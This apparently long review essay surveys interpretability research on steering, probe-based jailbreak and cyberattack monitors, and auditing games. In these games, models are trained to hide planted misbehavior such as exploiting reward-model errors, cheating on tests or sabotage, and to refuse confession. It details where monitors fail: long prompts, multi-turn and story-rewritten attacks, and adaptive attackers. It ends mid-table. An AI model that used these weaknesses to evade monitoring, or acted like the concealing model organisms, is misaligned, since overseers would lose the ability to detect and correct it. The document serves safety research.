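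These tasks may favor prompting because each target is easy to put into words. Developers might want steering most for behavior that instructions don't control, such as a fault that persists even when the model is told to avoid it. This objection is fair for formatting rules but less persuasive for tool use or unsafe actions, where prompting did poorly and steering was hardly better. Cai and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning, the second strongest alternative to steering in AxBench.

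Successful steering is also weak evidence that anyone has understood the model. If a steering vector represented one concept, adding more of it should produce more of that concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward a different task at each of four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer the model toward one task but, when added together, steer it toward a third, unrelated task. These results show that a vector can steer a model without representing any single concept, but Hewitt built the vectors to behave this way, and ordinary steering vectors may not.

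### Reading single neurons

SAEs and most steering vectors need training, which takes compute and often labelled data. A model's own neurons can be used without this extra training. Each neuron computes a number from the current activations, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the running total that later layers take as input.

Shone and Dunlap argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed, as long as one also examines what they add. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to text about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

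*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons for detecting harmful text and steering behavior. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and the words they promote. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

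For detection, neurons therefore seem most useful when a developer has no labelled examples, perhaps because the kind of misuse is new. The steering result makes it harder to justify training an SAE to steer behavior. But on RealControlBench, a written instruction usually does better than trained steering methods, so matching those methods is not much of an achievement.

### Probes in working monitors

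Anthropic's first system for blocking jailbreaks, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used separate language models rather than probes to check each prompt and response. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor in which a linear probe screens every exchange. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model and makes the decision. The first stage can tolerate many more false alarms than a system that refuses outright, because it only passes exchanges on. Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Testers then spent more than 1,700 hours attacking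 it, and none found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The probes account for only part of the improvement. Before adding them, Anthropic had introduced a better classifier that judges responses together with their prompts but uses more compute, and had then cut its compute use by a factor of 5.4 with a two-stage design and more efficient software. Adding probes cut compute use by a further factor of 8, bringing the total reduction to more than 40-fold. If the better classifier initially added one and a half times the original 23.7% compute overhead, as Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests, the final system adds roughly 1%. It is harder to tell how much of the accuracy gain came from the probes, because the underlying language models and the design also changed. On a fixed set of jailbreaks,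 however, probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned classifiers, and combining the two worked better than either alone, which suggests that they make different mistakes.

Google's probes for detecting cyberattack requests show where a simple probe fails. The table gives error rates from Kramár and colleagues for the plain linear probe, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

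| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
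| Missed attacks rewritten as stories by an AI | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted total | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose that 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each, and that the 899,900 tokens of harmless code around it score −1 each. The average is

(100 × 5 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −0.999

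which is almost the same as for harmless code alone. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so a short harmful passage still stands out. Its first stage is also a small neural network, so it is not linear. The near-perfect linear probe in DeepMind's 2025 experiment had only short prompts to judge, and that result did not carry over to prompts of the length Gemini accepts.

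The selected probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language-model monitors it nearly matches, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn and rewritten attacks as Flash did. The weighted error obscures this weakness because it counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense when almost all users are honest. When Kramár and colleagues had the probe handle clear cases and pass the uncertain 8% of prompts to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Neither the probes nor the language models stopped attackers who adapted to the monitor, and even publicly known jailbreaks got past almost every monitor at least 1% of the time.

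AUROC, the usual score for a probe, can make a monitor look better than it is because it averages over all possible thresholds, while a working monitor has one threshold and a strict limit on false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 for two monitors that combine activations with other observable signals. With false alarms limited to 5%, they caught 64% and 72% of the cases they were meant to catch. On a third benchmark, in which agents meet malicious instructions hidden in the data they retrieve, a probe with an AUROC of 0.922 caught none of 38 cases at the same limit, though this test was slightly smaller than the study's own rules required.

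Agents make false alarms harder to control, because a monitor checks them many times during one task. If each check has a false alarm rate α, and the checks are independent, then over n checks

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If each check has a 1% false alarm rate (α = 1%) and a task has 50 independent checks, about 39% of harmless tasks would trigger an alarm. Real checks on the same task are not independent, so a developer has to measure the false alarm rate on many whole tasks. In another test, the study had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting the threshold. A monitor with a 10% false alarm rate would still have about a 9% chance (0.9²³) of raising no alarm on any of them.

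Probes may become more valuable as their main competitor, monitoring a model's written reasoning, becomes less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. This matters mainly for detecting a model's own unwanted plans, since a user's request for help with a cyberattack is in the text anyway. Probes have a much shorter record of detecting such plans than of detecting such requests.

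### Does a probe count as interpretability?

Interpretability's record in detection and steering depends on whether probes count as interpretability. Probes are cheap and accurate enough for commercial monitoring, but the field's other methods have mostly performed worse than simpler ones.

Marks argues that a probe used only as a classifier is a baseline from outside interpretability. An engineer who builds one needs labelled examples and access to activations, but doesn't have to know how the model represents cyberattacks or what it does with that information. The probe outputs a score with no explanation. One argument for counting probes as interpretability is that interpretability researchers developed them to study what the layers of a network represent. Another is that probes work only because models represent many properties in a form that is easy to read out, which is itself a finding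 about their internals.

The stricter view fits the definition of interpretability as explaining how a model produces its outputs. On that view, the deployed probes are evidence that access to activations is useful, not that explanations are. A company deciding how to monitor its model can use the probe either way, but the distinction matters to a funder who wants to know whether better explanations lead to safer models, because the success of probes provides little evidence about that.

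The classification also affects what the SAE results mean. Marks suggests that researchers should think less of SAEs in particular when another interpretability tool beats them, but should conclude that fewer tasks need interpretability than they had supposed when a method from outside the field does. By his classification, DeepMind's experiment is mainly evidence against the usefulness of interpretability for spotting harmful requests, and only secondarily evidence against SAEs.

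Marks would count a detector as an application of interpretability if people used their understanding of it to change it. He and his colleagues did this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They examined the SAE features behind its guesses and switched off the ones related to gender, without needing labelled examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too. Marks accepts that this made the result less impressive, but argues that the approach could still help where no list of words captures the unwanted cue. Another commenter doubted that developers would often face this problem, since they could put the same effort into collecting better data.

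### Finding what nobody has labelled

Defenders of SAEs say these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. An SAE needs no labels, so one of its features may reveal something nobody was looking for, as the question-mark feature did at DeepMind. Smith and colleagues accept much of this argument. They moved away from research on improving SAEs but kept them for investigating puzzling behavior and faulty datasets.

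Kantamneni and colleagues found two more examples. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often disagreed with the labels and was often right. Three language models, by majority vote, judged 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels to be wrong. In another dataset, for telling AI-written text from human text, a leading feature responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a period, so a classifier could score well without learning anything else about them.

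Simpler methods could find both faults. Logistic regression trained on the grammar labels also flagged sentences that were wrongly marked as grammatical. When the researchers ran a classifier for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The SAE's one clear advantage was its accuracy on the mislabelled sentences, where its single feature did considerably better than logistic regression, probably because the SAE had not been trained on the wrong labels.

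However, the researchers tested whether these simpler methods could reveal the fault only after an SAE feature had already shown it to them. Punctuation is easier to recognize as the problem in a list of tokens after an SAE has identified it. To measure how much the SAE helps researchers discover faults, one team would have to search without it and without knowing what a team using it had found.

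Comparing two versions of a model is a natural task for testing interpretability tools against simpler methods. Developers often want to know what a round of fine-tuning has changed, and they can't label examples of a change they haven't noticed. With an SAE, they can look for features that have become more or less active. The simplest alternative is to have a language model read both versions' answers to the same prompts and list the differences, which requires no access to the internals. Another is to compare neurons directly, which doesn't require training an SAE. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to identify neurons behind deliberately planted behavior and to help an auditor find that behavior. Training an SAE for this task is worthwhile only if it reveals changes that these simpler comparisons miss,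 or reveals them sooner.

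## Do interpretability tools help auditors find hidden misbehavior?

An auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong with an AI model, or whether anything is. Defenders of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) expect them to be most useful in this situation, and researchers test that expectation with auditing games.

In a typical auditing game, a red team trains a model to have an unwanted behavior and then trains it to conceal that behavior, since an auditor could otherwise just ask the model about it. Researchers call this kind of model a "model organism". Auditors who know nothing about the training receive the model and a set of tools. When their time or budget runs out, they report what they think is wrong, and the red team grades the report against the behavior it trained. To measure how much a tool helps, researchers run the game with and without it and compare the shares of correct reports.

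### One hidden objective and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the first large game of this kind. Reward models are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and the red team invented 52 errors they might make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly. The red team also trained it never to admit this objective.

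Four teams of researchers investigated the model. After an open-ended period, the red team told each team about one of the 52 behaviors and asked for its root cause and for other behaviors with the same cause. The three teams that answered correctly had all found the small set of training documents about reward-model errors, after which they could read the full list or ask the model for it. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

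The best-performing team used an SAE, and one researcher found the incriminating documents in only 90 minutes. The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until they found one that responds to text about reward-model errors. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by using the same sentence as a query for semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to the query and doesn't use the audited model. The search probably worked because the sentence and the documents are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the team's success with the SAE may not show that they extracted a secret from the model.

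The SAE did better than search in another case. Suppose an auditor notices that a model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text returns only more recipes. But some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were related to reward-model errors. Anthropic switched these features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence that an SAE can connect a behavior to its cause where search fails, although the researchers already knew the cause when they looked.

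The game did not measure how much the SAE helped. The teams differed in members and access as well as methods, and Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. The teams also could not play again without the SAE, because they now knew the answer.

Researchers can run AI agents on the same game as often as they like, because every run starts from the same state. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools solved the same game in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and pooling many agents' findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to solving the game.

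However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that these agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the audited model but failed with one trained without the documents about reward models. The SAE may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search for those documents.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single game can't show whether a tool works on other models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. For each behavior, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it.

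They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method trained the model to imitate answers that a language model had edited to remove any confession. The stronger method also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this step, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

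The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and a language model counted the run as a success if any of them matched the planted behavior. A run could succeed with nine wrong guesses, so the success rate doesn't penalize false accusations. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target.

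| Tool added to chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the second model | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. These tools can reveal things the target has learned to hide in ordinary answers, but they helped only when a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time.

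White-box tools were less successful, and their effect depended on how the target was trained. The table compares the average of five such tools with chat alone.

| How the behavior was planted | Training against confessing | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
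| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Some of the tools helped more than the average gain of 6.7 points suggests. Honesty steering, which is meant to make the target more honest, scored 11 points below chat alone on those models, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. The strongest were activation oracles and steering toward the kind of answer that prefilling produces. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any class of model.

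Even so, text completion with a second model succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the same targets, so the white-box tools had no uplift over the best available baseline even where they worked best. Part of text completion's lead may come from how the researchers made these targets, since a model trained on documents about its own behavior may write similar documents when asked to continue a text. On the hardest targets, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

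The comparison also put some white-box tools at a disadvantage. The SAE, logit lens and oracle tools returned results only for 50 fixed, general prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to examine a suspicious answer it had just received. General prompts are also unlikely to bring out a behavior that appears only in special circumstances. For example, one planted behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent find it. With user sampling and a second model, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one target and 14 of 16 on another, because the targets generated messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic.

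### Why useful evidence failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated the tools without the agent, using a language model to check whether the tools' outputs contained evidence of the planted behavior. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate. This "tool-to-agent gap," as the researchers call it, is another case where the score claim fails.

One reason is that agents underuse good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had plain text completion, it never used the tool. When a second model wrote the prompts, text completion reliably revealed certain behaviors. The agent with the plain version succeeded on those same behaviors only about 15% of the time. Agents also used prefilling badly, often supplying words that the target would probably have written anyway.

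Tools can also distract an agent from methods that work. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found the planted concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 of 64 for agents with chat alone. But they found deference to users who are wrong more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17.

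Finally, an agent can see relevant evidence and fail to form the right hypothesis. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a clue close to the planted behavior, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this kind of cheating. Agents can also misread black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described another target's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, agents mistook it for flattery.

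In the SAE's best case, the agent avoided all three problems. The target was skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. With the SAE, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the target about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. This shows that an SAE can lead the agent to ask a question it would otherwise rarely ask. However, the researchers chose this case because the SAE helped. On the same target, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

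The kind of behavior also mattered in *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), which audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. The auditing agent had 15 turns, and each use of a white-box tool took two turns that it could have used for questions. All three white-box tools helped on models with a racial bias, but on models with an age bias, honesty steering lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Agents without white-box tools did best on models that openly used the bias in their written reasoning (ρ = 0.79), where an auditor can find it by reading what the model writes.

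### Asking about activations

Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools in AuditBench, although the agent couldn't choose the questions. The tool ran one standard question through the oracle five times at each token and returned the answers, some of which were too general or noisy to be useful.

Another problem is that an oracle's answers can depend on how the auditor words the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that small changes in wording shifted their scores by as much as 10%. The oracles also gave confident false answers, and the question itself can prompt such answers. If an auditor asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes because the question makes that answer plausible. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) receives no question, so if its text mentions Russian, the auditor has better reason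 to think the activation contains that information.

### How a natural language autoencoder is trained

In the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer (V) receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs, from which the reconstructor (R) rebuilds the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt one:

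error = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. To give it a starting point, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads many passages and describes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this warm start, the pair's reconstructions typically explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

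The two copies then train together. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that gave smaller errors, while the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activation more accurately from the same descriptions. A penalty for moving the verbalizer too far from its starting point helps keep the text readable. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

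### False statements that reconstruct well

This training does not reward the verbalizer for writing true statements. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. If a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, the reconstructor could learn the swap and rebuild every activation perfectly, but a person reading the descriptions would mistake each animal for the other.

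*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can explain most of the variance even when almost none of its claims are true. The researchers trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way and another with a warm start on false descriptions written by Claude. The normal NLA explained 70% of the variance and the other explained 68%, but only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims and 0.7% of the other's were true of the text. Joint training had lowered the normal NLA's share of true claims from 21% after the warm start.

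Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate than the small NLAs. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a text's theme are true, as are 28% of those that name an entity and 24% of those that give a detail. Yet its reconstruction score is lower than either small NLA's, at 61% of the variance explained. A reconstruction score is therefore a poor way to judge which NLA's claims an auditor should trust.

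The score is even less informative about single claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) changed 1,517 claims in an NLA's texts, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got clearly worse for only about 2% of them. The test misses some claims that matter, so the true share is probably higher, but most of the score came from the gist of the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend that auditors look for themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, and confirm important findings with other methods. Their evidence for the first two rules comes from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. Auditors mostly want to know about the model's unstated reasoning, which the transcript doesn't show, and those two rules may not work as well for claims about it.

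More training doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B on tasks designed to resemble parts of an audit. All measures improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs became worse at revealing how the model solved mathematics problems and when a book was written. A developer who chose the NLA with the best reconstruction score would have missed others that were better at these two tasks.

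Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during a short final stage of training, using a language model as the judge. This made the claims substantially more accurate with little harm to most other results. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the NLA's texts became vague and full of hedges.

### Auditing with a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested whether NLAs help in the 2025 auditing game. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the published game. They gave it different combinations of chat, an SAE, an NLA and a search tool for the training data. Neither the SAE nor the NLA had been trained on the documents about reward models, but the NLA started as a copy of the target, so it could inherit what the target had learned from them.

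| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA on win rate | Effect of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rose from under 3% to 12–15% | No reliable gain |
| Early training data only, including the documents | No benefit | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Rose | No reliable gain |

The win rates without training data come from Anthropic's summary of the trial. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found text that described the behavior as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE showed features for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. This is the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can help in an audit, though the agent still failed in at least 85% of runs.

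Agents that could search only the early training data did better than agents that could search all of it. Agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly searched there. Agents with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. For them, the NLA was close to a distraction. The NLA therefore helped when agents had no data or searched in the wrong place, though a better search strategy could have replaced it when they searched in the wrong place.

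Agents using the NLA did not find significantly more of the target's odd behaviors. The NLA mainly helped them connect behaviors they had already noticed to a common cause. It would therefore help a developer understand why a model misbehaves, but would add little to a list of faults to repair.

The researchers also had the advantage of earlier work on this target, which had found a feature for reward-model errors at the layer where they placed the NLA. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned the target's individual biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and might have to train several NLAs.

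NLAs have had mixed results on other auditing tasks. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. The NLAs beat a black-box baseline at detecting emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow task, but did worse than the best methods for comparing models. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several white-box methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would affect the model's behavior.

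### A grading rule that credits internals

In the NLA trial, a report succeeded if it showed that the target model had learned that its behaviors exploited documented errors in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rubric from the earlier agent study gave too little credit to reports that showed this from the model's internals instead of its training data, so they added a clause to credit evidence from internals. Two of the researchers then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the automatic grader agreed with them, then kept it fixed for all runs.

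The clause corrects a real bias, since a rubric that recognizes only training data would make a white-box tool look useless even when an auditor used activations to reach the right conclusion. But the clause also affects the baseline. An agent with only chat access has no internals or training data to cite, and the target's training discourages it from confessing, so the agent might guess the right cause and still fail for lack of acceptable evidence. Some of the gap between under 3% and 12–15% may therefore reflect what counted as evidence.

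The clause could also help agents with the SAE, so it doesn't explain why the NLA did better. Still, an NLA can produce a phrase like "known reward model biases", which fits the clause almost exactly, whereas an SAE user has to infer the connection from separate features. The NLA's developers also wrote the clause. Grading every report under both rubrics would show how much the change mattered. A simpler remedy would be to grade only the stated cause and hide from the grader how the agent found it.

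Either way, the trial can't measure how often the NLA leads agents to flag a normal model, because its only target had a hidden misbehavior. Auditing games can measure this by including normal models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behavior, which made them much easier to catch than the target in the NLA trial.

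### What an auditing game can establish

A well-run auditing game measures how much one tool helps one kind of investigator find one kind of planted behavior. An average over many targets depends on which ones the researchers chose to build. Across AuditBench's four classes of model, the gains and losses from white-box tools almost cancel out. Sheshadri and colleagues would have reported a gain of nearly 7 points if they had built only the easiest class, and a loss of nearly 4 points if they had built only the two hardest.

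The ranking of black-box and white-box tools may also change with the behavior. Black-box tools outperformed white-box tools on AuditBench, but Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. A game can't show by itself whether a planted behavior resembles one that arises by accident.

Uplift for one investigator may not carry over to another either. AI agents sometimes lose track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so a tool that fails with an agent might still help a human auditor. A stronger investigator may use the same tool better but also need it less. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate at inferring an essay writer's native language from an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate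 than Qwen from the essay alone, so an NLA had less room to improve its accuracy.

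## Do results on deliberately altered models carry over to ordinary ones?

Auditing games use model organisms because researchers who plant a behavior know what the audit should find. A developer who audits a new model before release is looking for behavior that nobody planted. A tool's success in the games is evidence about how well it will work in such an audit only if planted behaviors leave the same kinds of signs in a model's activations as accidental ones, and recent experiments suggest that they often don't.

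### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant a behavior by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data devoted to that behavior. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) builds on work by Minder and colleagues showing that this leaves easily readable traces. Minder and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between a narrowly fine-tuned model and its original, and amplified that difference while the model wrote text. The text was often enough to reveal the planted behavior.

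*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an even simpler giveaway in models trained to keep a secret word. An auditor looks at the activations where the model's reply begins and flags any concept that appears nowhere in the conversation. If the model represents "tree" and nobody has mentioned trees, "tree" is probably the secret. An accidental fault, such as misreading a certain kind of code, need not involve any out-of-place concept, so this method may not detect it.

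Minder and colleagues also found that their methods worked less well when the training data included unrelated material. Auditing games may therefore be easy partly because of how researchers make the models.

### One behavior, seven ways to train it

Szablewski and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by planting the same three harmless behaviors in different ways in OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, models with about a billion parameters each. The behaviors were treating eight false claims about baking cakes as true, favoring Italian dishes whenever food comes up, and mentioning submarines in any military conversation.

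Six of their seven training methods altered a finished model. The researchers trained it on demonstrations of the behavior, documents describing the behavior, or pairs of answers that taught it to prefer the one showing the behavior. They used each kind of data alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, meant to be more realistic, repeated one stage of OLMo's original training with the behavior worked into that stage's data. This was possible because OLMo's developers have published all its training data. In all, the researchers trained 61 models.

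The comparison would have meant little if some of these models had shown the behavior more strongly than others. Suppose one model mentions submarines in 90% of military conversations and another in 30%. If a tool finds the behavior more easily in the first, the training method may be responsible, or the behavior may just be more conspicuous. AuditBench, the earlier collection of 56 target models, did not control for this. Szablewski and colleagues measured

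expression rate = answers showing the behavior / answers to prompts meant to trigger it

and adjusted the amount of training until all versions of a behavior had similar rates. With a few exceptions, each version ended up within 6 percentage points of the realistic one. The researchers also had a language model read ordinary outputs and try to guess the behavior. They left some of the submarine models out of the main results because it came too close.

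They then applied activation oracles and three other white-box methods, mostly using prompts unrelated to the planted behavior. Success still varied widely between models that behaved alike. The training method that made the behavior easiest to identify also varied with the behavior, the tool and the underlying model. Most consistently, the realistic versions were among the hardest. A language model that interpreted the oracles' answers identified the behavior 10.8% of the time in these versions, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

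Distillation made the behaviors even harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues trained another 96 models, each on answers written by a model of the other family that already had the behavior. At equal expression rates, success with activation oracles fell to 16.3%, about two-fifths of the rate for the directly trained models. It was lowest, at 5.6%, when the model that wrote the answers had learned the behavior from pairs of answers. They suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style that leaves its own mark on a model, and that a distilled model avoids this mark because it learns only from another model's ordinary-sounding answers.

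Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered success in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four. When the researchers retrained the submarine models on synthetic data instead, the behavior was just as strong but harder to read. Shuffling the order of the training data had little effect, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the main result, although the researchers checked this only for the cake facts.

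These are tiny models with harmless habits, and a large model's tendency to deceive might be easier or harder to detect. The realistic method also altered only one stage of training, and the researchers expect that behavior acquired earlier would be harder to detect. But the study is a good reason to distrust any ranking of tools based on one or two ways of making model organisms, including AuditBench's. The tools' best results also generally required comparing the altered model with the original. A developer can compare a new model with an earlier checkpoint, but the difference includes everything training changed in between.

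### Explaining behavior that nobody planted

Testing the tools directly on natural behavior requires many examples whose causes are known. Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system of AI agents that finds unexpected behavior and tests its causes by editing the prompt. In their August 2026 study, they judge explanations by how well an explanation lets an observer predict what the model would do if the input were different, a measure called counterfactual simulatability.

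CHIVE gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags surprising behavior. An agent then proposes a cause, edits the prompt to test it, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior still occurs. The agent runs roughly 10 to 15 of these experiments per behavior, and a separate judge checks whether they support its explanation.

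In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down and adds the second. Called with 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses. Names such as "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so Gemma was apparently relying on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

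Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. Each item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a particular behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep only clear cases, they used edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points for the true items and by at most 15 for the false ones. The false items are still plausible, because the investigating agent had chosen to try each of those edits.

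A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus up to five queries to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) or a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The table gives the AUROC for three predictors on 1,294 items about Gemma.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
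| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
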